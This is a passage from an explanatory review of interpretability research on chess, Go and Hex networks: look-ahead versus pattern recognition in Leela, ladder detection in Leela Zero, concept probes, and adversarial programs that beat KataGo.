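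The evidence is also weaker here than for single lines. The groups Cruz reports contain 36 to 111 puzzles, and the effects are smaller. In at least half of the puzzles, the network already noticeably preferred one of the moves. Cruz also built some positions by hand with two different mates in two, and in these L12H12 did connect squares from different lines. But Leela sometimes missed both mates, and such positions may be too unusual to reveal much about its normal play.

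### Tracing the g6 puzzle in a newer network

These experiments show where some of the information is and one route it takes, but not the procedure that produces it. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to follow the whole computation in BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network that also has 15 layers. They replaced the parts of each layer with approximations made of "features", components that each respond to something fairly specific. Each approximation has 16,384 features, but only 30 are active on any square. Some features follow the movements of knights, bishops and kings, much like the piece heads in the older network.

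The researchers removed features one at a time to see which affected the probability of a given move, then linked the important ones in a diagram. The diagram for the g6 puzzle includes features that represent the black pawn's defence of g6. Features at h4 represent the rook's attack, and features in the last layer carry that information back to g6. A different method thus found the same path in another network, with information passing from the future mate to the current sacrifice.

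Lin and colleagues give more detailed measurements for a position in which White can mate immediately by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. The mate works because a bishop on d3 protects the queen and Black's rook does not guard h7. BT4 gave the mating move a probability of only 28.8 percent, less than it gave another capture. When the researchers copied the feature for the rook's coverage onto h7, as if the rook guarded that square, the probability fell to 9.3 percent. It also fell when they weakened the network's record of the bishop's control of h7. The features seem to represent which pieces control which squares, which a network would need to judge whether any combination works. But this position is a mate in one, so it involves no later moves.

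Lin and colleagues compared the 100 most influential features for each of the network's two top-rated moves and found that the two sets overlapped by 7 percent on average. When the network's confidence in its top move was high, the overlap was below 2 percent. Rival moves therefore depend largely on separate features, as Cruz's results also suggest. Part of this separation comes from the network's design, which computes each move's score from that move's start and end squares.

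The approximations leave out some of the network's activity, and many features have no clear interpretation. Taufeeque and colleagues identified the weights that extend a Sokoban path by one square and those that stop it at a wall. Nobody has found the equivalent steps by which the chess network selects h4 as the rook's destination, or stops selecting it when a piece on h6 blocks the mate.

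## Look-ahead or pattern recognition in chess

Overwriting what the chess network Leela stores at h4 makes it less likely to sacrifice the knight on g6. Jenner and colleagues treat such effects as signs of look-ahead. In 2024 the LessWrong author p.b. objected that a network without look-ahead would show the same effects if it had learned enough multi-move patterns.

In *What is the difference between multi-move pattern recognition and lookahead/search?*, a comment on the team's blog post, p.b. describes how such a pattern might develop. The network first learns that the knight sacrifice is often good in positions like the g6 puzzle, and sometimes plays it where it doesn't work. With more training, the network learns the exceptions, such as a black knight on g2 that guards h4, or a black bishop on d2 that can retreat to h6 and block the mate.

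According to p.b., success on these puzzles already shows that the network tracks such conditions, including whether the rook can use h4. Patching and probing can locate this information but can't show how the network arrived at it. Look-ahead, in p.b.'s sense, is a general procedure that goes through the predicted moves and assesses the resulting positions, so it should also work for combinations the network has never seen, whereas a learned pattern works only for the type of position that produced it.

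### A scale of generality

Jenner answered that look-ahead and pattern recognition differ in degree. A network could learn the g6 combination for exactly those squares, or a version that also works on the other side of the board, with the king on a8. It could also learn that the pawn on h7 doesn't really protect g6, because capturing there opens the h-file, which would apply even if the piece landing on g6 were not a knight. Each version covers more positions than the last, and Jenner guessed that Leela is somewhere in the middle. His main evidence was that the same attention heads seem to handle future moves in many different positions.

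p.b. agreed that Leela probably has general components, for example to work out which squares a bishop can reach. But if no training game had included a piece blocking this mate, p.b. argued, a pattern network might register that the bishop can reach h6 and still play the sacrifice, because nothing had taught it to connect the two. Jenner thought that this, too, came in degrees. A network that had seen a bishop block a rook's mate on h4 might or might not apply the lesson to a rook on h3, to other files, or to mates by other pieces.

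### A test with composed problems

In September 2024, p.b. published a test based on Leela's estimates of its winning chances. If Leela finds the first move of a combination by looking ahead to the mate, its value network should estimate a high chance of winning for White, but the estimate could stay low if Leela picks the move by recognizing a pattern.

p.b. collected 193,704 chess problems from the website of Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition. Composers invent these positions and usually try to make the solution hard to guess, so patterns from ordinary games should be less help than usual. p.b. removed problems with unusual rules and checked the solutions with Stockfish, which left 54,424. In many of these White is so far ahead that several moves win, and the difficulty is to find the fastest mate, which Leela's training does not reward. p.b. therefore kept only the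 1,895 problems with a single winning move, of which 1,274 were mates in fewer than ten moves.

Leela ranked the winning move first in just over half of the 1,895 problems. Overall, it solved deeper mates more often than shallow ones. It put White's chance of winning at around 40 percent for the mates it solved, regardless of depth, and around 30 percent for those it missed. The estimate also varied with the material on the board. When White was far enough behind in material, the estimate dropped to about zero, even in problems where Leela had ranked the winning move first.

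p.b. concluded that Leela recognises features that often accompany a strong attack, without determining whether the attack works, and that deliberate calculation cannot account for a substantial part of its success with puzzles. But p.b. acknowledged that the results would also fit a network that relies mostly on patterns and occasionally looks ahead.

The result on depth is hard to interpret. p.b. suggested that short problems have more surprising first moves because the composer has fewer later moves in which to put something clever. The trend is the opposite in puzzles from real games, where Lin and colleagues found that the newer Leela network BT4 solved 99.6 percent of mates in one, 89.0 percent of mates in three and 70.7 percent of mates in five. Long combinations depend on more conditions and would also be harder to learn as patterns, so this decline isn't evidence of look-ahead either.

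The deepest mates do support p.b.'s view. Cruz found only faint signs of look-ahead at the seventh half-move, the last in a mate in four. If that is near the network's limit, Leela must be solving longer mates without looking ahead to the final position, perhaps by choosing the first move because of a pattern or a gain that comes earlier in the line.

### Lucky first moves

Jenner replied that the problems might be so hard that Leela often got the first move right partly by luck, because the move looked natural for reasons unrelated to the win. His team had tried to exclude such cases by discarding puzzles that a much weaker network could solve, but p.b. had not used this filter. Jenner predicted that the weak network would give the right first move a fair probability in p.b.'s problems. He also expected Leela to be less confident on these problems than on his team's puzzles and to go wrong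 fairly often later in the line. If so, patching would have smaller effects. No one tested these predictions in the discussion.

p.b. had considered a filter of this kind but expected the opposite complaint, that choosing puzzles a small network fails would stack the test against a larger one.

In his reply, Jenner defended his team's results but claimed little about the rest of Leela's play. He thought it quite plausible that look-ahead explains only a small part of the network's strength, and he expected most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns. He had already said in the comments on his team's blog post that the mechanisms they found seemed much less common in random positions. He added that much of Leela's strength comes from very good decisions in ordinary positions, whose benefits add up over a game.

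Jenner and p.b. therefore agree that Leela depends heavily on stored patterns and is far from a general search program. They differ over what to call the mechanism in the selected puzzles. p.b. argued that a network needs less stored knowledge once it develops a real search procedure, so it should start to discard that knowledge at some point in training. Jenner also thought that Leela had not reached such a point, but he doubted that a sharp turning point exists.

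### Leaving a combination out of training

p.b. proposed an experiment that could separate the two explanations. Researchers would train a network to predict both the best move and whether the position contains a forced mate. They would then remove one type of combination from the training for mate prediction only. With the g6 combination, for example, the network would still learn to play the knight move, the pawn capture and the rook move, but its training would never label such a position as a forced mate.

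If a mating combination were omitted from training, a network with look-ahead could still follow the moves it predicts, recognise the final position as checkmate and report a forced mate. A network that relies on patterns would not have learned to connect the combination with mate. p.b. expected a success rate at or near zero. Jenner expected the network to succeed if the omitted combination was narrow, but was less sure about a broad class such as all back-rank mates, in which a rook or queen mates a king trapped on its home row.

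Jenner also pointed out that success would be more likely if the two predictions shared most of the network. A success would then be ambiguous, because the shared layers might already mark the knight move as decisive, and the network could use that mark to predict mate without assessing the final position. Removing the combination from all the training data would be a cleaner test, but it would require finding every close variant in an enormous number of games and training a new network. p.b. also suggested retraining Leela on helpmates, problems in which both sides cooperate to reach checkmate. Neither Jenner nor p.b. expected the outcome to be easy to interpret.

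The closest existing experiment is by Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They trained a chess transformer on data like that of Ruoss and colleagues, but removed all positions that can arise only after a pawn promotes, such as those with three white queens. On puzzles with such positions, the network found the whole solution 54.7 percent of the time, slightly below its 58.8 percent on ordinary puzzles. It did much worse on artificial boards with up to four rooks and 15 knights, where its move matched Stockfish's first choice only 2 percent of the time. However, White has so many winning moves on these boards that some of the mismatches may not be mistakes.

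The puzzle result shows that the network does not need to have seen the exact set of pieces before. But a familiar combination can still be recognizable after a queen is added, so a network that is good at recognizing patterns could do just as well. Mészáros and colleagues also tested the network on Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back rows at the start. Against weakened versions of Stockfish, it ranked between skill levels 2 and 3 in ordinary chess but between levels 0 and 1 in Chess960. Its strength apparently depends partly on familiar arrangements, which matter less to a program that searches. On Lichess, however, its ratings in the two games were about the same, perhaps because its human opponents also rely on familiar arrangements.

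### Reading a move from each layer

Sandmann and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) searched for look-ahead in puzzles that Leela gets wrong. They used the logit lens, which shows the output a network would produce if its computation stopped early. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the technique for language models in 2020.

Each layer in Leela adds its results to a running total for every square, and after the last layer the output stage turns these totals into move probabilities. To find which move Leela would choose after layer 10, the researchers replaced everything that later layers would add with zeros and ran the output stage on the resulting totals. They kept the rescaling that Leela applies after each addition, so the output stage received numbers in their usual form. Unlike a probe, this method involves no training, so it can't learn to solve the puzzle itself.

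The researchers held a tournament between versions of Leela cut off at different layers. The full network has 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14.

| Last layer used | Tournament rating |
|---|---|
| None (input only) | 351 |
| 5 | 993 |
| 10 | 1082 |
| 12 | 1356 |
| 13 | 1670 |
| 14 (full network) | 2268 |

Playing strength rises quickly at first, barely changes in the middle layers and then rises steeply. The top-ranked move also changes across the layers. One of the published examples resembles the g6 puzzle with the colours reversed. Black gives up a knight on g3, White's h-pawn captures it, and Black mates on h6. The top-ranked move is a capture in the early layers, a check at layer 9 and a quiet rook move at layer 12. The knight sacrifice ranks first only in the final output.

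### Solutions that disappear

An earlier layer of Leela can also rank the correct first move of a puzzle highest when the full network does not. Sandmann and colleagues call these cases forgotten puzzles and found 8,648 of them, using essentially the same filters as Jenner and colleagues. They also required the full network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50 percent once the earlier moves were on the board, so Leela can finish these combinations if the first move is played for it.

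In one position, Leela narrowly misses the correct move, a queen sacrifice on b1. After layer 13 of its network, the sacrifice has a probability of 57.0 percent and a quiet pawn move to b5 has 8.9 percent. In the final output, the sacrifice has 36.0 percent and the pawn move has 36.1 percent, so Leela plays the pawn move.

In 63.4 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the right move is still first after the last layer's attention heads, and it loses its place in the final step, which processes each square separately. This is some evidence against chance, which could put a move first at one of more than a dozen layers.

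The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3 percent of the forgotten puzzles and starts with a check in 76.9 percent. Leela plays a quiet move instead in 68.3 percent of them. The correct line ends in mate in 45.6 percent, and about half of these are mates in two, as long as the g6 combination.

### Look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues then took the tests that Jenner and colleagues had run on solved puzzles and repeated them on forgotten ones. The network still assigns some probability to the right move in a forgotten puzzle, so the researchers can measure whether an intervention lowers it.

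The results were similar to those in solved puzzles but somewhat weaker. Patching the target square of the third half-move again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. A probe identified the third half-move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in the solved ones. In 61.6 percent of the puzzles, removing the single entry in head L12H12 that carries information from the third half-move's target square to the first's did more damage than removing all the head's other entries.

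The researchers also tested whether the earlier layers needed this information to find the solution. They used 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had shown signs of look-ahead and the right move ranked first after layer 13. Cutting the one entry removed the right move from first place in 29.9 percent of these puzzles, while cutting all the head's other entries did so in 9.8 percent. Another head, L13H3, partly duplicates the connection, and cutting the entry in both heads removed the right move from first place in 44.4 percent.

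These percentages are lower bounds, because the information may also travel by other routes. Still, in more than half of the puzzles, the right move stays first without this connection. The evidence supports the view that many of the temporary solutions depend on an active mechanism, but it does not show that all of them came from look-ahead.

### A preference for safe moves

To find out what replaces these solutions, Sandmann and colleagues measured how each layer's preferred moves affect four quantities from an old, handwritten version of Stockfish's evaluation. These are the safety of the player's own king, the vulnerability of the opponent's king, the threats the player makes and the threats the opponent makes. They calculated the change in each quantity for every legal move, then averaged the changes, weighted by the layer's move probabilities.

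Leela's early and middle layers favour attacking moves, while its late layers put more weight on protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats. This shift raises the average change in king safety, weighted by the probability a layer gives each move. Suppose a sacrifice lowers the safety of the player's king by 0.2 and a quiet move raises it by 0.1. If a layer gives the sacrifice 70 percent and the quiet move 30 percent, the average is −0.11. If a later layer reverses the probabilities, the average becomes +0.01.

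To test whether this shift causes the losses, the researchers changed the network's activations. On positions from ordinary games, they calculated which change in a layer's activations would most increase the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats. They then pushed the activations in the opposite direction, a technique called steering. Steering worked best at layer 13, where it recovered 71.7 percent of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6 to 92.4 percent. Steering in random directions helped much less.

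This is good evidence that a preference for safe moves keeps the right move from ranking first. It is weaker evidence that steering restores a solution the network had already worked out, because with the same change Leela also solved 34.4 percent of the puzzles it had not solved at any layer, where there was no lost solution to restore. Steering seems partly to make the network favor attacking moves more, and these are right far more often in puzzles than in ordinary play. Steering also made Leela fail 129 puzzles in the general set that it had previously solved.

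The late layers help much more than they hurt overall, raising Leela's rating from 1670 to 2268. Leela has apparently learned to avoid sacrifices because most of them are bad, and it also avoids some that would win.

Lin and colleagues describe a possible parallel in BT4, in the position with the queen mate on h7. When they suppressed the feature that detects White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate, the probability of the mating move rose from 28.8 to 90.6 percent. They suggest that BT4 gave too much weight to defensive considerations connected with the pawn. But this is a single position, and the pawn also protects White's queen, so suppressing the feature may simply make the network more likely to move the queen.

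### What search would have chosen

Leela learns its move probabilities from the visit counts of a search, so the final layers might be reproducing a mistake in the training data. Sandmann and colleagues checked this by running the training search on the forgotten puzzles with its original settings. On average, 93.1 percent of the search's visits went to the correct move, which received the most visits in 99.4 percent of the puzzles. If these positions had occurred in training, the network would have learned from targets that strongly favoured the solution. The positions probably never occurred in training, and the network instead applied a preference that suits the positions it was trained on.

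The full engine also solves the forgotten puzzles if it has enough time to search. But it takes longer to find the correct move because the final layer gives that move a low probability, just as a low prior delays any sacrifice in this kind of search. The engine needs less search if it takes its priors from layer 13 instead. On puzzles that the network already solves, the final layer's priors are more helpful.

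### Winning chances and chosen moves

Sandmann and colleagues also reported that Leela's estimate of its chance of winning averages 63.0 percent in puzzles it solves and 21.6 percent in forgotten puzzles. This gap is much larger than the one p.b. found in composed problems, where the estimates were 40 and 30 percent. Part of it comes from how the researchers chose the puzzles, since the solved set includes only those where Leela gives the right move a probability of at least 50 percent.

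The size of the gap does not show whether Leela has calculated the win. The researchers found that Leela's estimate for a position is close to the average of its estimates after each possible move, weighted by the probability of playing that move. For the forgotten puzzles, this average is 23.0 percent, and Leela's direct estimate is 21.6 percent. The same reasoning could explain p.b.'s result. If Leela gave a winning move a 50 percent probability of being played, and estimated a 75 percent chance of winning after it and no chance after any other move, its estimate for the position should be about 38 percent. An estimate near 40 percent could therefore result simply from Leela dividing its probability among several moves.

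However, the low estimate in forgotten puzzles also counts against the idea that Leela has fully worked out the win. Before the right move is played, Leela rates a draw as the most likely result, and the estimate rises to 75.6 percent only afterward. If Leela had followed the line to checkmate and registered the outcome, the estimate might have risen earlier. But the late layers could be suppressing that outcome in the estimate too, since the choice of move and the estimate both depend on those layers.

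### Whether this answers the pattern objection

Jenner had told Filan in 2024 that he suspected look-ahead was always running to some extent, even when it had little influence on the move. The forgotten puzzles fit this guess and show that look-ahead can be active and support the right move without determining which move the network plays. A wrong move is therefore weak evidence that look-ahead is absent. This limits what p.b. or anyone else can conclude from the share of problems a network solves.

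The pattern objection still stands because Sandmann and colleagues used the same kinds of test that p.b. had criticised. A learned pattern could favour the sacrifice in the middle layers, and a broader preference for quiet moves could override it in the final layers. If anything, the results show that patterns matter even where look-ahead is active, since a learned preference often determines the final choice of move.

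An informal test that Jenner described to Filan has the same limitation. In a few positions with two routes to mate, Leela's evaluation stayed high when Jenner's team disrupted either route alone but fell when they disrupted both. A network that looks ahead along each route would behave this way, but so would one that had learned two patterns. The team did not develop the test into a systematic experiment.

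It is also unknown how the late layers produce the preference for safe moves. Forgotten puzzles occur in several Leela networks, but the researchers tested their causes in only one. They chose the puzzles partly because a weaker network found them difficult, not because Leela's training lacked similar combinations. Whether the mechanism in the middle layers could find a type of combination absent from training has not been tested.

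## How Go and Hex networks represent groups and forced sequences

In Go and Hex, a stone stays where the player puts it, and its value depends mostly on which other stones it connects to. Forced sequences can run for dozens of half-moves, far longer than the chess combinations in the last two sections. Some are so regular that a beginner can predict the result without reading every move. These regular sequences help show whether a network looks ahead or recognizes patterns, because following 40 half-moves one by one takes far more computation than checking the one feature that decides the outcome.

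### Ladders and ladder breakers

Go players place black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19×19, and try to control more territory than the opponent. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026), which tests language-based Go programs, defines the basic terms. Stones of one colour connected along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the whole group by occupying the last one. A group with one liberty is in atari. An eye is an empty point surrounded by stones of one colour. A group with two separate eyes is safe, because the opponent can't fill both.

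A ladder begins when White puts a black stone in atari and Black can avoid immediate capture only by adding a stone next to it. The longer group has two liberties, White takes one of them, and Black is in atari again. This repeats in a staircase across the board until Black reaches the edge and loses the whole group. But if a black stone, called a ladder breaker, already stands in the staircase's path, Black can connect to it and escape.

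A ladder takes four half-moves to advance one square diagonally and about 60 to cross the whole board. A single stone at the far end can determine whether White should start the ladder. A program can work this out by playing through the sequence or by checking whether a stone lies in the ladder's path.

A threat forces a reply only if ignoring it is worse for the opponent than answering it. In one position from *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, Black can threaten two white stones, but White does better to give them up and play elsewhere. Black's estimated chance of winning is 1 percent after making the threat and 50 percent after playing at a more important point. A network that treated every atari as the start of a forced sequence would play badly.

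### A ladder signal in Leela Zero

Go programs have often misjudged ladders. To help with this, KataGo's network receives an extra input that marks stones caught in ladders, as the program's author explains in the forum thread *A new run of KataGo released*. Leela Zero, an open-source Go program built on DeepMind's published AlphaGo Zero design, receives only the recent positions of the stones and whose turn it is. Du (2023) chose Leela Zero for this reason in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, an early use of activation patching on a game-playing network.

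Du made 50 pairs of positions in which Black could continue a ladder against White. The two boards in each pair differed only in whether White had a ladder breaker. Without search, the network gave the ladder move an average probability of 39.7 percent when there was no breaker and 3.4 percent when there was one.

To find where the network registers the breaker, Du patched activations from the board with a breaker into the run on the board without one. Leela Zero has 40 blocks of layers, with 256 channels in each. Patching channel 118 in the first five blocks accounted for 79.9 percent of the difference in log probability between the two boards. This patch alone would lower the probability from 39.7 percent to about 5.6 percent. The next most influential channel accounted for 15.7 percent of the difference.

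### Too early for a simulation

Each block has two layers of 3×3 filters, so information can move at most two squares per block in any direction. In one of Du's examples, information about the breaker must pass through at least four blocks before it can affect the ladder move. Channel 118 differed sharply between the two boards about as soon as this was possible.

A ladder that runs eight squares diagonally takes about 32 half-moves, but four blocks contain only eight layers of filters, so the network would have to simulate four half-moves per layer to play the ladder out. Checking the path is much easier, because the filters can pass a signal from a distant stone along the diagonal within those eight layers.

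Other results also suggest that the network checks the path. When Du moved a black stone so that there was no longer a ladder, the network's move probabilities changed completely, but channel 118 hardly changed. The channel apparently detects white stones in the relevant places whether or not there is a ladder, and the network combines this with other information later. The network has separate, similar signals for ladders in the other three directions, although the same rule applies to all of them. It was also much worse at judging ladders that had already run for longer than those in the dataset. These should be easier to judge by simulation because fewer moves remain. Du's explanation is that players almost never play ladders out, so long ones were rare in the training data.

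Much of the calculation remains unexplained. Du traced channel 118 back to 154 combinations of block and channel in the first four blocks, but these accounted for only 31.5 percent of the difference between the boards, or about 40 percent of what the channel carries. Du could not isolate the rest because it is spread too widely. The positions also used the simplest kind of breaker, a single stone in the path, and real breakers can be much more complicated.

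In the cases Du tested, the signal looks like a multi-move pattern, though a fairly general one, since the ladder and the breaker can be in many places.

### Where search helps and where it doesn't

A tree search can play out a ladder only if the network's priors and evaluations let it search far enough. In the forum thread *How LZ reads out ladders*, xela tested seven versions of Leela Zero, with 2,000 visits per search, on a position where White should start a ladder and a similar one where a ladder breaker makes this a mistake.

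| Network size | Prior for a working ladder | Prior for a broken ladder | Visits to the broken ladder | Started it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 blocks | 28% | 29% | 239 | No |
| 5 blocks, later version | 54% | 57% | 494 | No |
| 6 blocks | 53% | 54% | 494 | No |
| 10 blocks | 50% | 47% | 1,852 | Yes |
| 15 blocks | 88% | 93% | 1,983 | Yes |
| 20 blocks | 78% | 82% | 1,943 | Yes |
| 40 blocks | 97% | 3% | 4 | No |

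Every network except the largest gave the ladder nearly the same prior in both positions, so their policies responded to the ladder's shape but not to the breaker. In the five-block networks, the breaker was too far away for information about it to reach the ladder. The networks with 10 to 20 blocks had enough range, but their policies still didn't account for the breaker.

The small networks avoided the mistake by searching. The 10-block network also searched the ladder, but after several steps it wrongly rated the position as 79 percent in White's favour. That rating was high enough to end the search before the line reached the breaker.

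These are only two positions. Another forum member suggested that the largest network might have learned the crude rule that a black stone in the top right corner breaks ladders from the bottom left, and proposed moving the stone one point at a time to check. Du's positions varied the breaker's location, which makes such a rule less likely.

Even a large network could overlook a broken ladder. A player in the same thread started the working ladder with a newer version of Leela Zero, then placed a black stone in the ladder's path. The program's preferred reply for White did nothing to restore the ladder, yet only three of 1.3 million visits tried Black's escape. When the player put the escape on the board, the program detected the problem within about 2,000 visits. The low prior for escaping normally saves time, but here it kept the search from finding the refutation earlier.

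### Counting liberties

To count a group's liberties, a network has to identify which stones are connected, however far the group extends, and count each adjacent empty point once. Leela Zero sometimes gets this wrong. In a comment on Du's post, KataGo's creator David Wu pointed to positions where it fails to detect that a large group is in atari, or that a particular move would put the group in atari. He took these failures as a sign that such networks have no correct, general counting method and instead learn many layered rules of thumb, which almost always work but fail in combinations too rare for training to correct.

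A network's failure on a large group doesn't by itself prove that it learned an incorrect procedure. A correct procedure that passes counts from stone to stone could also run out of layers before reaching the end of a long group. But Leela Zero's largest network has 80 layers of filters, which should be enough for most groups.

The network may also be estimating how many moves a capture would really take, rather than the literal number of liberties. Wu noted that strong players care about this practical number. Suppose a group has two liberties, one of them an eye, and the opponent has to make a protective connection before filling the other. Capturing the group takes three moves, so in practice it has three liberties. Training rewards winning games, which would favor learning the practical number. That would explain some odd counts, but a group in atari is usually one move from capture by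 either measure.

In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu explained why a general rule is hard to learn. When two groups race to capture each other, the result depends on which liberties they share, whether either has an eye and how big it is, and sometimes on a third or fourth group. Players have rules of thumb, such as that a big eye beats a small one, but every rule has exceptions. Circular groups, which people have used to beat superhuman programs, are one case where the networks' rules fail.

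Another example is a famous problem from an 18th-century Japanese collection. It contains a string of more than a dozen stones in atari that the opponent can't capture right away without losing a larger race. Wu said that a program trained only for normal play was "basically hopeless" at it. He then trained KataGo for a week on games that began from this position, and it learned to follow most of the existing human analysis and found several new moves. The same kind of network could therefore handle the position once it had enough experience with it. This supports Wu's view, because a network with a general method for judging such races should not have needed a week of practice on one problem.

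### Go vocabulary in network activations

Human players also describe positions in terms of eyes, cuts and walls. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) tested whether networks represent these concepts too. They collected 9,524 games with reviewers' comments and trained simple probes on two networks. One had learned to imitate recorded games and played as well as a good amateur. The other, ELF OpenGo, had learned by playing itself.

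One set of probes predicted whether a position contained a feature defined by a hand-written rule, such as a wall of four stones in a row. The other set predicted whether the reviewer's comment contained a given Go term. Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random position with the feature or term above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| What the probe predicted | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
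|---|---|---|
| Features found by rules (average) | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Terms in comments (average) | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| "Pincer" | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| "Ko" | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| "Atari" | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| "Eye" | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| "Cut" | 0.64 | 0.65 |

Simple rules can find the rule-based features on the raw board, and probes for these features worked best in early layers, so we can learn less from their high scores. The comment terms were easiest to decode from later layers, which could mean the networks build up more abstract concepts.

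But the probes' scores also depend on what reviewers chose to mention. The probe for "atari" scored only 0.69 on the imitation network, even though that network's input sorts stones by their number of liberties and so contains the information needed to detect atari. Tomlin and colleagues point out that reviewers often don't mention obvious things. The ordinary word "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than most Go terms, probably because it tends to appear in comments on certain kinds of position. Tomlin and colleagues do not argue that either network uses this information to choose a move.

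### Bridges in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons, and each tries to connect two opposite edges with an unbroken chain. Stones are never captured. The basic connection is a bridge, which is two stones of one colour that don't touch but share two empty neighbouring cells. The two stones form a group because if the opponent takes one of those cells, the player can take the other and connect them.

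Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, examined an AlphaZero-style program that plays Hex on a 9×9 board. The program used an eight-layer network and searched 64 positions per move. As Black, it won 92 percent of its games against MoHex, a strong Hex program. The researchers studied nine concepts, including bridges, larger connecting shapes, links to the edge, Hex's version of ladders, and "dead" cells, which can't affect the result no matter who fills them.

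Researchers trained probes on a Hex network's activations to tell boards that contain a concept from boards that don't. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, which kept the information but destroyed the shapes that matter in Hex. The probes did much better on the real boards. Concepts that offered an immediate win were easiest to decode from the final layers, and those that mattered later in the game were easiest to decode from the middle layers.

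To test whether the program uses the concepts, the researchers built positions in which the outcome depended on using one of them. In the bridge tests, White plays in one of the bridge's two cells, and Black has to take the other or lose. The program began to improve on these tests about halfway through training. Its search passed them before its policy network did, and its test results improved before the probes' accuracy did. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search finds the concepts first and the network then learns them by being trained to match the search.

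It makes sense that search succeeded before the policy network did, because a small search can find the right reply to a bridge without representing bridges. Success with search is therefore weak evidence that the network's own representation matters. The policy network's later success is better evidence, but the researchers did not edit the activations to check whether the information their probes decoded produced the reply.

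The program did not always use its concept of dead cells when choosing moves. It got better at avoiding these useless moves, but at the end of training it still made them in about 25 percent of the tests. Training may not have discouraged them, since it rewarded winning however long it took. In one game, the program chose a slower win when both options scored above 0.98. The chess transformer that chose a slower mate over a quick one also did not favor the faster win.

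### Networks that see the whole board at once

Newer networks are less restricted by distance. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared two ten-block Go networks. One used only small filters, while the other replaced three of its blocks with transformer blocks, which let every point receive information from any other in a single step. They trained both networks on human games, then froze them and added a small output stage to predict whether a group in a ladder would escape. The predictions were right 59.15 percent of the time with the first network and 80.01 percent with the second.

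Half the ladders in the dataset ended in escape, so always giving the same answer would score 50 percent. Uncertain predictions counted as wrong, so the first network's score of 59.15 percent may understate its ability to predict ladders. The low score is still consistent with the result for xela's 10-block network, which could not distinguish working ladders from broken ones. Ten blocks of filters are barely enough to carry information across the board, and they leave few layers to process it.

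The second network's attention patterns sometimes matched the way human players group stones. In one Hex position, a pattern highlighted only the black stones needed for a winning connection. In a Go position, another linked three black stones to the distant stone they could escape to. These are selected examples, and the researchers did not change the patterns to test whether the network's moves depended on them.

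KataGo has since moved to transformers. In 2026, the analysis service AI Sensei reported in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that the new design misread fewer complicated fights with the same amount of search. Information in such a network does not have to travel two squares at a time, so Du's argument from timing would not apply to it. However, *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that a network built entirely as a transformer was still vulnerable to the circular-group attack, so faster communication does not solve every problem with groups.

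### Label, status or plan

A network could group stones by giving them a shared label, a value that every stone in the group has and no other stone does. None of these studies tested directly for such a label. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses KataGo's predictions of who will own each point to map how groups influence one another. But the researchers identified the groups from the rules of Go before using KataGo's predictions, so the map describes how those predictions relate to the groups and doesn't establish that the network divides the stones in the same way.

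There is better evidence that networks represent a group's tactical status, such as whether it can escape from a ladder or will survive to the end of the game. Wu wrote in a comment on Du's post that a small network he had trained only to predict human moves developed something that looked like a map of who would own each area. A network can represent a group's status correctly without representing the moves that would save or capture it. It can also be very confident and wrong, as with the broken ladders.

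A plan for a group would have to include the moves. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) examines programs that produce a complete plan, in the form of a tree that proves the result by including a reply to every attempt to refute it. Among networks without search, the Hex network's bridges come closest because each of the opponent's two possible intrusions has its own reply, but that plan is only one reply long.

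Ladders show how a long sequence can appear without a stored plan. In xela's tests, some networks gave a prior of only about 1 percent to Black's first attempt to escape from a working ladder. Once that stone was on the board, the next two ladder moves were often their first choices. xela suggests that strong programs rarely start ladders that don't work, so in their training games, a player who had begun to run was usually right to continue. A policy network could play out dozens of half-moves this way, choosing each one from the current position.

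## How people beat superhuman Go programs

Circular groups became known as a weakness of Go programs through an opponent built only to beat KataGo. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes this program, which the researchers first reported in 2022. It wins nearly every game against KataGo, even when KataGo searches enough to beat any human, but one of the researchers, a Go novice, beat the program twice. It played more than 2,300 games on a public Go server, which ranked it about 17 kyu, a beginner's grade.

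### Training against a fixed KataGo

KataGo learned by playing itself. Wang and colleagues instead trained a program, the adversary, by having it play a fixed copy of KataGo and learn only from its own side of each game. The adversary uses tree search, but at positions where KataGo is to move, the search runs KataGo's network and picks a reply according to the network's probabilities. This predicts KataGo's replies fairly well, although it leaves out KataGo's own search. The adversary started with random weights against an early, weak KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers switched to a stronger version or gave KataGo more search visits.

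The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass when ending the game meant KataGo would lose under the computer scoring rules. After the researchers blocked such passes, this adversary lost all 1,000 test games. The researchers then trained a second adversary with about 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. This one lets KataGo build a large group that loops around and connects to itself, then surrounds the loop and captures it.

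| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits per move is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer. The adversary used 600 visits per move, and giving it more did not help.

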